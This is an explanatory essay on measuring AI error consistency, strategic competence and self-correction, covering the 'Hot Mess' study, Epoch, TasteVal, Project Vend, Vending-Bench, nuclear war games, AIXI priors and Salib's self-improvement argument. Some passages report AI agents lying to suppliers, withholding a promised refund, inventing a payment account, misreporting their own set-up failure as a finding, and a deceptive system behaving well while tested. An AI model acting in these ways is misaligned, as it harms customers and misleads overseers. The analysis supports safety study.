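Researchers chose to publish KataGo's ring and GPT-4's family puzzle because they are striking. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure more generally how much of a model's error is consistent. They did much of the work in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic.

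They borrowed a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around their own average. Suppose a bathroom scale reads 1 kg too heavy on half the mornings and 5 kg too heavy on the other half. On average it reads 3 kg too heavy, so its squared bias is 9. Each reading is 2 kg away from that average, so the variance is 4. The average squared error is (1 + 25) / 2 = 13, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

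Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance / error

The scale's error-incoherence is 4/13, or 31 percent. A scale that always read exactly 3 kg too high would have an error-incoherence of 0, and one whose readings varied but were right on average would have a value of 1. Most of the error in the commuter's estimates is bias, because she always underestimates her walk to the station, while her random slips are variance.

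The difference between bias and variance matters in practice because asking a model several times reduces only the variance. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, the bias stayed the same and the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, so averaging eight would leave an eighth of the variance. Nezhurina and colleagues had found that a majority vote wouldn't help models on the hardest versions of the Alice puzzle, where the most common answer was wrong. Actions in the real world are also hard to average, because an agent that has deleted a file usually can't go back and try again.

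### What the hot mess study found

The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, which comes in many sizes. Each model usually tried each task at least 30 times. The tasks were:

- multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge;
- SWE-bench, in which an agent repairs real software and automatic tests check the result;
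- questions about how the model would behave in situations relevant to safety, such as when someone wants to disconnect it.

The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface.

In all of these settings, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. When asked about being disconnected, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers across attempts, although the researchers chose this example because its answers varied unusually often.

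Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of both kinds. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest ones, though this last trend was noisy. In the step-by-step task, larger networks had clearly higher error-incoherence. They learned to locate the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, which would still be dangerous.

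The paper's name comes from a theory that co-author Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed in 2023, which holds that the more intelligent something is, the less its behaviour looks like the pursuit of a single goal. He asked one group of people to rank 60 people, organisms, organisations and AI models by intelligence, and another group to rank them by coherence. Within each category, the more intelligent ones were ranked as less coherent. But only 11 people did the ranking, and the question about coherence combined having a single goal with not undermining oneself. A large company that pursued many unrelated goals well would look incoherent next to something with only one goal, even if the company never undermined itself.

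### Why a better model can look less coherent

The measure is easy to work out on SWE-bench, where a model either passes or fails each test. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and p is the probability that the model passes a given test.

- The perfect score is 1 and the average score is p, so the squared bias is (1 − p)².
- The variance of a result that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p).
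- The error is the sum of these, (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p, which is simply the failure rate.
- Error-incoherence is therefore p(1 − p) / (1 − p) = p.

| Passes | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 10% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

On a single test, then, error-incoherence equals the pass rate, so a better model scores as more "incoherent" until it stops failing altogether. The replays of Mythos 5's attack are an example, if we count holding back as a pass. When the model had all the evidence about the victim but no explicit order, it attacked in all 25 runs, so its error-incoherence was 0. When it was ordered not to attack, it attacked in only three of 25 runs, which is better behavior but raises its error-incoherence to 88 percent.

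A low figure also doesn't show that a model keeps making the same mistake. A model that passes one time in ten might fail in nine different ways, but the test would score all nine as 0, so the formula would count 90 percent of the error as bias.

With several tests, error-incoherence is less closely tied to ability. Suppose one model passes each of two tests half the time, which gives it an error-incoherence of 50 percent. A better model always passes the first test and passes the second 20 percent of the time. Its average pass rate is higher, at 60 percent, but all its errors are on the second test, so its error-incoherence is only 20 percent. An improvement can therefore raise or lower error-incoherence, depending on where the remaining errors are.

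This arithmetic makes it hard to draw conclusions from comparisons between models of different sizes. It is less of a problem for the finding about length. Longer tasks are usually harder, and a lower pass rate on any one test would reduce error-incoherence, but Hägele and colleagues found that it rose.

The result also depends on what counts as the same task. A model might always be right on two versions of the Alice puzzle and always wrong on the other two. If each version is a separate question, the model has no variance and its error-incoherence is 0, but if all four count as one puzzle, it is right half the time and its error-incoherence is 50 percent. Hägele and colleagues repeated each question without rewording it, so their method would treat an error that depends on a question's exact numbers as consistent.

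### What critics said

Difficulty might explain the finding on length, since models may both think longer about harder questions and answer them less consistently. Hägele and colleagues tried to control for this by splitting the attempts at each question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was about the same in both, but the longer attempts were much less consistent.

This control is good but not conclusive. Another critic points out that a question may have only one answer reachable by a short argument but several reachable by a long one. Long attempts would then produce more varied answers because of the question, even if long reasoning didn't make the model less reliable. Telling models to reason for longer had a much smaller and opposite effect, slightly reducing error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. So it would be wrong to conclude that thinking longer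 makes a model incoherent.

In the post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a writer using the name RobertM objects mainly to the word "incoherence". If a model's variance is 0.001 and its bias is a thousand times smaller, nearly all of its error is variance, so it counts as almost completely incoherent even though it is rarely wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM therefore thinks the measure provides very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would pursue a bad goal. A deceptive system could also behave well during testing, and its few visible errors might look random.

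RobertM also accuses the researchers of stressing the results in which larger models were less coherent, when most of the experiments on size showed no change or an increase in coherence. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, larger models made more consistent errors on four of five groups of questions.

Another reader noted that acting unpredictably is sometimes the best strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move soon loses, so a perfect player would look incoherent.

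One reader defended the research by arguing that a very capable system with a wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach it, and would do much the same thing each time. Inconsistent failures are therefore some evidence that a system isn't skilfully pursuing a wrong goal. This argument is reasonable for the systems in the study, but gives little reassurance about a system that can tell when it is being tested.

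One of the paper's authors agreed with some of the criticism, replying that "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what the team had measured. The author also accepted that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for superintelligence. The revised paper uses "error-incoherence", and its summary calls the finding about length the most robust and the relationship with intelligence inconsistent.

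Hägele and colleagues also noted an important exception. They chose tasks with a clear right answer, so what developers had rewarded differed little from what they wanted. Where the two do differ, training teaches the model the wrong thing, and a more capable model does it more reliably. The researchers expect this kind of bias to make up most of the remaining error as models improve. If training did favour convenient conclusions in Mythos 5, as Järviniemi and colleagues suspect, the model's repeated attacks are an error of this kind.

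## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to strategy

Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with a clear right answer. Strategic decisions, such as a company's ten-year plan or a government's choice between war and retreat, don't have one. They take strategic competence, which is the ability to choose an overall course well when feedback is rare, late or absent. Developers have mostly trained AI models on work that someone can check, and people disagree about how much of the resulting skill carries over to strategy.

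### Why strategy might lag behind

In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, the computer engineer Wei Dai argues that high-level strategy, like philosophy, gets little or no feedback from reality, so developers have to rely on people's evaluations when they train a model. In an interview with Dai, Forethought discussed whether this makes it inevitable that AI's wisdom will lag dangerously behind its skill at coding, maths and science.

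Luck makes the lack of feedback a bigger problem. If one plan succeeds 60 percent of the time and another 50 percent, it takes about 400 trials of each to be fairly sure of finding out which is better. A model can attempt 400 proofs in an afternoon, but nobody can fight enough wars to compare two strategies this way.

Human graders can make up for the lack of checkable answers only if they can recognise a good plan. If they overrate plans that sound confident and well organised, training will teach the model to write plans like that, and a more capable model will learn to do so more thoroughly.

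Wei Dai suspects that strategy may be much easier to train than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what they are aiming for and because it is continuous with smaller strategic problems that developers can already train on. A model that has practised thousands of simulated price wars might learn something useful for a real one. He would like people to work deliberately on training AI systems in strategy, partly because he hopes the systems would then see the danger in building their own successors.

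Some of his readers doubt that strategy needs special work. One expects strategic competence to "largely track general model capabilities", and another thinks better general reasoning would be enough. Programming offers some support for this view, because models have improved at writing maintainable code even though automatic tests can check only whether a program runs, not whether it will be easy to change in two years. Both sides expect models to get better at strategy, but they disagree about whether it will keep up with models' other skills.

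### Ordinary work at a research group

The most recent evidence favours Wei Dai. Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. In the November 2026 round, Hong found that none of six models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

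*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October round, in which work was scored by the share of a grading checklist it satisfied. One task was to run a pilot experiment on other AI models. GPT-6 Astra set those models' output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented the failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. A careful researcher would have suspected the set-up first.

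The models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that involved judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. This is what we would expect if Wei Dai's argument is right. But some of the failures may have been a mismatch with one organisation's taste. For example, Fable 5.1 saw many of Epoch's charts and still produced a cluttered one, which an Epoch designer would judge more harshly than an outsider would.

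The choice of tasks also affects the result. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If the group keeps removing tasks that models can do, models will keep failing the rest, however much they improve. The best average rose from 65 to 82 percent in under a month. Changes to the test could explain part of that rise, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that models are not improving.

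### Choosing experiments

Models do much better at planning research when they get quick feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) set eight open-ended AI research problems, on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Test-takers, whether models or people, could only describe experiments and interpret the results. A separate AI agent, the same one for everyone, wrote and ran the code, so the test mostly left out programming skill. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing time on a single chip.

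Jaffe and Sherburn score a model by how much computing time it saves. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a result and the model reaches it in 20, the model has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost an average of $282, compared with $9,123 for the experts'.

The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and they had to design their experiments without AI help. Each problem went to only a few of them (at least two), and Opus 5.5 competed against the best attempt on each problem. On average, it beat the best of a small group, which is easier than beating the best of all 24 each time. It refused to do one of the eight problems, but leaving that problem out for everyone barely changed its score.

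This is strong evidence that models can plan well on problems with no single right answer. It is much weaker evidence about strategy, because the scores usually came back in under ten minutes and contained little random noise. Even with such good feedback, Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result in the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed. The best human attempts began by measuring how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that.

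The researchers also looked for original ideas by having a model label 540 of the final submissions. None contained a component that was new to the literature, but neither did the experts' submissions, which makes this limitation seem less serious.

The result most relevant to Wei Dai's argument comes from a smaller experiment, in which Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of the problems with two models, this time without telling the models how the work would be scored or showing them any scores.

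| Model | Multiplier with scores visible | Multiplier with scores hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Each model lost half of its multiplier or slightly more when the scores were hidden, although with only four problems this could be chance. The experts could see their scores, so the hidden-score column probably understates how well the models compare with people. Opus 5.0 without feedback still did far better than Opus 4.5 with it, which supports the view that strategy follows general ability.

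None of this tests whether a model can choose a problem worth solving. Anthropic tried to measure that with the AI Safety Taste Evaluation (TASTE), which consists of 92 pairs of research proposals rated by experienced researchers. The model has to pick the proposal in each pair that the researchers preferred. Anthropic estimates that other researchers would agree with those preferences 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, scored 60 percent at its highest effort, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The preferences are opinions about proposals that nobody has carried out, so a model's choice could occasionally be right even when it differs from the researchers'.

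### Simulated nuclear crises

Strategy often involves an opponent who may be lying. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, making 21 games. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intended move and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. They moved simultaneously, and their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

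In 95 percent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76 percent, the crisis escalated to threats to attack the other country's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose something slightly less extreme, but a random accident built into the game escalated it to all-out war. No model picked any of the eight options that involved making a concession.

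The rules rewarded this escalation, mad as it looks. Whichever side took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a big enough lead won the game, so a player who made a concession would usually have lost sooner. Escalation had drawbacks, since both sides lost forces and a nuclear action had a 5 to 15 percent chance of going further than the player intended. But mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, and civilian deaths were not part of the victory conditions.

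In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly avoided using nuclear weapons, and it lost all four that it played against other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six out of eight. If deadlines made no difference, the chance that its six losses would include all four open-ended games would be about 3 percent. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different storylines, which might have caused the change.

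Escalation was therefore often the right move for a player that wanted to win, but we can't be sure that the models chose it for that reason. They saw verbal descriptions of the options, without the numbers that determined who gained territory, and they may have been imitating Cold War writing on strategy. In some scenarios, they also read that the opportunity might not come again. So we can infer little from the 95 percent figure about what the same models would recommend to a real government, which would have to weigh the deaths.

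GPT-5.2's restraint is the more interesting candidate for systematic stupidity. It detected that its opponents were exploiting it but didn't change course, which was stupid if its goal was to win. But when it played itself, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling in 40 turns, by far the best result for anyone living in those countries. Payne suspects that training on human ratings had made it averse to escalation. If so, it may have put another goal ahead of territory.

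The models' forecasts are easier to criticise, since a bad forecast is a disadvantage whatever the player wants. Near the end of one game, Claude had a commanding lead and judged that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. In another game, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real attack, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would hold back. Claude went further than it had announced in 60 to 70 percent of its more aggressive moves, and its opponents never adjusted, although the game showed them its record.

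The models repeatedly made this last mistake even though they had the information to avoid it. People often make it too, and Payne had no human players to compare the models with. All three models are now several versions out of date.

### Running a shop

A shop gives more realistic feedback than a war game, because a shop that prices too low starts losing money at once. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, in an experiment called Project Vend. When someone offered the agent $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

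The agent's discounts were the clearest case of systematic stupidity. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25 percent off when almost all of its customers were Anthropic staff. The agent called this an excellent point and announced a plan to stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

In the second phase, later in 2025, newer models (Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5) ran the shop, and losing weeks became rare. Better tools and procedures explain much of the improvement. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and it had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer. Anthropic also added a second AI agent as chief executive. This helped less than one might hope, because the second agent approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for every one it refused.

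The agents remained far too easy to persuade. They were keen to sign a contract to buy onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee mentioned that the United States had banned trading in onion futures in 1958. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal*, with their own version of the shop, persuaded the agent to give its stock away. Anthropic thought the cause was the models' training to be helpful, which made them act like a friend who wants to be nice. If so, a more intelligent model could have the same fault, since the agent in the first phase already understood the argument against discounts.

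Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business that allows a fairer comparison between models. In the first version, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the most money on average but sometimes failed badly. In one run it treated the business as closed and reported the continuing $2 daily fee to the FBI as a cybercrime. In the second version, a model starts with $500 and trades for a simulated year. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing with about $8,000 on average, so it is unlikely to have failed that way often.

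Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, so Opus 4.6 was still far from running the business well. It had also become ruthless. Told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, it lied to suppliers and promised a customer a refund that it then decided not to pay. This carried no penalty in the simulation, just as most nuclear attacks carried none under Payne's rules. A real shop that cheated its customers would probably lose them, but a model that had practised only in the simulation would have no way to learn this.

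### Telling a lasting gap from a short delay

Models can improve at everything and still be worse at strategy than at maths, so we can't learn much from today's gap between the two. It is more useful to ask how long models take to reach the level in strategy that they have already reached in checkable work, and whether that delay is growing.

TasteVal allows a rough estimate of how far models fall behind without feedback. Since December 2025, the best models' multipliers have doubled about every three months. With the scores hidden, Opus 5.0's multiplier was lower by about one doubling and Opus 4.5's by about 1.3, a lag of three or four months. The newer model was no further behind than the older one. The lag would hardly matter if real strategy worked like this, but in almost every run with hidden scores, the models built their own test data to find out how they were doing. A government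 can't do that before it decides on a war.

Other tests show fast progress too. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models went in six months from struggling with the strategy video game Slay the Spire to winning over 90 percent of games at its basic difficulty. The game takes real planning, but every game ends in a clear win or loss. Freelance work is a better comparison, because people have to judge the results. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best AI agent originally matched a paid professional on 2.5 percent of a set of freelance projects, and that Claude Fable 5 has since done so on 15.8 percent. Some of the increase comes from better software around the model. These projects also have a client who can look at the result, which someone writing a ten-year plan doesn't have.

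How long models stay weak at strategy depends largely on whether they improve at it without being trained on it. In a discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that training on one hard-to-check benchmark carries over very well to others, since models would probably be much stronger already if it did. If developers need good graders for each new kind of judgement, models will stay weak wherever those graders don't exist. Wei Dai's critics expect strategy to improve along with general reasoning, in which case the weakness should fade even where nobody is grading.

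Researchers could test this by asking successive models for advice on real decisions made after their training ended, such as product launches or changes in local policy, using only what was known at the time. They would wait a year or so and compare the advice with what happened. They would need hundreds of decisions because luck affects every outcome, and it would be hard to work out what would have happened if people had chosen differently. If newer models gave steadily better advice, it would look as if skill at strategy was improving, only later than skill at checkable tasks. It would be worrying if human graders rated the advice more and more highly while it worked no better than before.

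## Whether a capable system can find and correct its own errors

Even if human graders can't tell good strategic advice from bad, the system that gives the advice might learn to. A repeated mistake keeps hurting its results, so a capable system should notice this, find the cause and change what it does. Its stupidity would then be temporary, as with a commuter who is late every morning until she starts leaving five minutes earlier.

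This argument assumes that the mistake produces evidence. The commuter keeps arriving late, so she can learn that she allows too little time. If she had been certain the train would crash and so had never taken it, she would have no journeys to learn from, however intelligent she was.

### An ideal agent that never learns better

AIXI, the unbuildable agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score, is a good test of the argument because it has unlimited computing power and never makes a slip in reasoning. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *From AGI to ASI*:

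1. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every environment that a computer could simulate. Simpler environments get higher probabilities.
2. After each action, it sees what happens and how much reward it gets. It then raises the probability of the environments that predicted this best.
3. It chooses the action with the highest expected reward in the long run, given its current probabilities.

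AIXI explores only when it expects the information to bring more reward than it gives up by exploring. No other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over environments weighted by AIXI's own prior, though another agent can do better in any particular environment.

The prior depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity. For a system that only makes predictions, changing the language adds at most a fixed number of mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such limit holds for AIXI, because its actions determine what it observes.

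The LessWrong post *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid* illustrates this result with two possible worlds, Heaven and Hell. Suppose an agent presses one of two buttons every day. The left button always gives a reward of 0.1. In Heaven, the right button always gives a reward of 1. In Hell, pressing it once means the agent never gets a reward again. The agent starts out 95 percent sure that it is in Hell, so it expects an average reward of 0.05 a day from the right button and presses the left one.

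The left button gives a reward of 0.1 in both worlds, so after a million presses the agent is still 95 percent sure that it is in Hell. If it is in Heaven, it will miss out on nine tenths of the available reward forever.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter's theorem covers any policy that a computer could calculate, such as "always press left". They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has a finite number of possible actions and observations, and that it discounts later rewards enough to keep the total finite. Call the policy π, and let ξ be any prior that gives every environment some probability. Choose any number ε above zero, however small. Then there is another prior, ξ′, which also gives every environment some probability and has this property:

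If the agent has followed π so far and V(π, ξ, h) > ε, then the next action in π is the only best action under ξ′.

Here h is everything that has happened so far, and V(π, ξ, h) is the reward that someone who started with ξ would now expect from continuing with π, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

To build ξ′, Leike and Hutter invent an environment called ν. It behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π, and pays zero for ever after the first departure. They then mix the two:

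ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

Only the ratio of the weights matters, so the agent gives ν a probability of 1/(1 + ε). If ε is 0.01, that is about 99 percent.

- If the agent keeps following π, ν and ξ make identical predictions. Nothing it sees can change the 99 percent, and it expects a reward above 0.01.
- If it departs from π, it is 99 percent sure of getting nothing. Even if the other 1 percent brought the maximum reward, it could expect at most 0.01/1.01, or about 0.0099.

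So the agent never departs from π, and never learns that departing would have been safe. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the theorem to a slightly different setting and compares π to an arbitrary ideology that the agent obeys for fear of hell.

The agent can abandon π only if its expected reward from π falls to ε or below, when it has almost nothing left to lose. It may therefore abandon a hopeless policy but can keep following a mediocre one. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent gets a point for each correct prediction in a sequence of zeros and ones. A dogmatic prior can make it get only a third right, although tossing a coin would get half right. The threat doesn't work on an agent that cares only about its next reward.

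The dogmatic agent is a counterexample to the strongest version of the argument that stupidity is temporary. It makes no errors of logic, and its beliefs fit everything it has seen, so more computing power wouldn't help. It is harder to say whether the agent is systematically stupid, because it could try something else at any moment but has no reason to.

### Contrived beliefs and forced exploration

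Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose, and Leike and Hutter call the programming languages that produce such priors unnatural. Several readers of the LessWrong post expected an ordinary language such as C++ to avoid the problem. The post's writer had the same intuition but pointed out that it isn't a proof.

The bad languages are hard to rule out, even by requiring that a short program translate between the chosen language and some standard one. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic language needs only seven extra bits to run anything written in the standard language. The translation in the other direction has to include a description of π, which can also be short if the policy is simple. Someone would also still have to choose the standard language.

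The situation is plausible. Some mistakes in real life are permanent, and a person who believes that breaking a taboo will bring disaster may never test the belief. KataGo's blind spot may have a similar cause, since practice against itself rarely exposed the error.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than it otherwise would. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recommends Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. The agent with the two buttons would pick Heaven about one time in 20, and would then press the right button and discover its mistake. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) proposes the simpler method of having a variant of AIXI occasionally act at random. The agent's behaviour would eventually become nearly optimal, with a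 shortfall that depends on how often it explores.

But the agent might really be in Hell. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) examined this risk for agents that are certain to end up acting optimally in any computable environment. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. Assuming that the true environment never offers nearly perfect rewards for ever, the agent will, with probability 1, eventually either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which they count as being incapacitated.

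Optimality can also be a very weak standard here. An agent that has fallen into a trap counts as acting optimally, because no other agent could do better from inside the trap.

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that hands control to a mentor whenever it wants to explore. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less. This is a sensible compromise, but the agent is only guaranteed to do as well as the mentor. If the mentor also wrongly believes that the right button leads to Hell, the agent may never learn that it doesn't.

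One reader of the LessWrong post described a problem that no fixed amount of exploration can solve. Suppose two theories of physics fit all the evidence so far. An experiment could tell them apart, but it would destroy the universe if one of them were true. Whether to run it depends on how likely that theory is, and that depends on the prior.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom expects an imperfect superintelligence to repair itself gradually as long as its foundations are sound, so he thinks its designers should aim for a system sane enough to recognise its own failings. Those foundations include its prior and its decision theory (the rule it uses to turn beliefs and goals into choices). He worries that a machine could be competent enough to become very powerful and still have a flaw in one of these foundations.

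Such a flaw might not interfere with ordinary engineering. For example, a prior that gives some strange possibility a probability of zero does no harm until that possibility matters. Even then, no evidence can raise the probability, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. A machine with a flawed decision theory would also have to use that theory to judge any proposed repair.

### How often models guess

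Language models learn from an enormous amount of human experience, so they are much less likely than AIXI to start with an absurd belief and keep it for lack of evidence against it. But they may still fail to detect when they are likely to be wrong.

Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model says it is 80 percent sure, it is right about 80 percent of the time. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something related with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. It takes the questions that a model doesn't answer correctly and works out how often the model guessed instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm published these results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026):

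| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

The firm calls this the hallucination rate, but it counts only the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, so a model with a lower rate can still give more false answers. If a model knows the answers to 80 of 100 questions and guesses wrongly on 59 percent of the rest, it gives about 12 false answers. A model that knows only 30 and guesses wrongly on 20 percent of the rest gives 14. A model that refused to answer anything would have a rate of zero, the best possible score.

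The measure also doesn't show whether a model knew it was guessing. If a test gives a point for a right answer and doesn't penalise a wrong one, a model should always guess, even when it is only 5 percent sure. If a wrong answer loses a point, it should guess only when it is more than 50 percent sure. A well-calibrated model could therefore guess constantly if its training rewarded right answers and never penalised wrong ones.

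All four models are recent and highly capable, but their rates range from 4 to 59 percent. Different effort settings might explain some of this variation. General ability seems unlikely to explain most of it, so developers can probably reduce guessing a great deal without waiting for more intelligent models.

### Machines that monitor their own thinking

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI has become smarter without becoming equally wise, and that its main weakness is metacognition, the ability to monitor and manage one's own thinking. The paper's eleven authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Melanie Mitchell.

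They think people need wisdom for problems that calculation can't solve, for example because the goals conflict or because nobody can list the possible outcomes. People often use rules of thumb for such problems, but the rules can contradict each other. "Look before you leap" and "he who hesitates is lost" are both good advice in some situations. A person has to choose between them, check whether she has the information the rule requires, and notice if the result makes no sense. In one of their examples, a world-class cardiologist consults a junior colleague because she realises he knows more about the patient's history.

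Johnson and colleagues report that language models have some ability to find and correct their own errors. On easier maths problems, models can judge whether a step led in the right direction. Asking a model "could you be wrong?" can prompt it to give evidence of errors and biases it hadn't mentioned. But models are poor at judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence. They often give a plausible but false account of how they reached an answer, so asking a model why it failed is an unreliable way to find the cause.

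Models correct their errors much better when something outside them can reject a bad answer. Lean, a proof checker, could do that for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found. Epoch's research tasks had no such checker, and models relied on their first attempts and chose their own output over better human work.

Finding an error also doesn't guarantee that the correction will last. The agent in Anthropic's shop agreed that its discounts made no sense but offered them again within days. A model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so a lesson lasts only if the model can consult a record of it later or developers train the model on it. Genewein and colleagues list continual learning among the practical limitations of today's models.

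Johnson and colleagues blame part of the problem on training that scores a model's output but not its reasoning. An answer can please a human judge for the wrong reasons. They suggest having the model state its strategy as well as its answer, and rewarding it only if both are right. They also propose checkpoints at which a model stops and reconsiders if its confidence is too low, separate "auditor" programs that look for contradictions, and debates between independently trained systems. If none of this is enough, developers may need to change the models' basic design.

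These proposals come from an opinion article, and most still need testing. The debates look promising because a separately trained system is less likely to have the same blind spot. A model that only inspects itself may miss its own mistakes, much as people who read about a bias usually decide that others are more prone to it. The dogmatic agent's logic is flawless, so inspecting that logic would reveal no errors.

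Some of the suggestions could also introduce new errors. Johnson and colleagues mention a bias towards inaction when an action might cause harm. But Cheung and colleagues found that models already favour inaction more than people do, to the point of contradicting themselves. A system would need good judgement to know when to favour inaction, and that judgement is what Johnson and colleagues want to create.

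### Whether an AI would build a successor it can't control

An AI that can design a more capable AI has to judge in advance whether building it would be a mistake. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a system would usually choose not to build it, for the same reason that people worry about more capable AI: the new system might pursue goals that conflict with its maker's. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a more powerful system to collect steel, and the new system takes apart the computers that the first AI runs on.

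An AI can't pass its goal on to a successor just by copying it. Suppose its makers rewarded it for producing paperclips, but it learned to value bending metal. A successor trained with the same rewards might discover that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting instead, which would be a disaster by the original AI's standards. To pass on its real goal, the AI would have to find that goal among billions of weights, a problem human researchers are also trying to solve.

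Salib thinks the outcome depends on the order in which an AI acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning its successor (making sure the successor shares its goals).

| Order | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement, risk, alignment | Improves itself until it sees the risk, then stops until it can align a successor | Moderate |
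| Improvement, alignment, risk | Improves itself without stopping | High |
| Risk before the other two | Waits until it can both improve and align | Low |
| Alignment before the other two | Improves itself as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI systems to recognise the risk first because that is the easiest step. Most people can understand the argument, only a few can improve the best AI systems, and nobody has solved alignment. GPT-4 could already explain the risk. Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way". If alignment turned out to be easier than self-improvement, the dangerous orderings at the bottom of the table would become more likely, but people would probably also solve alignment soon.

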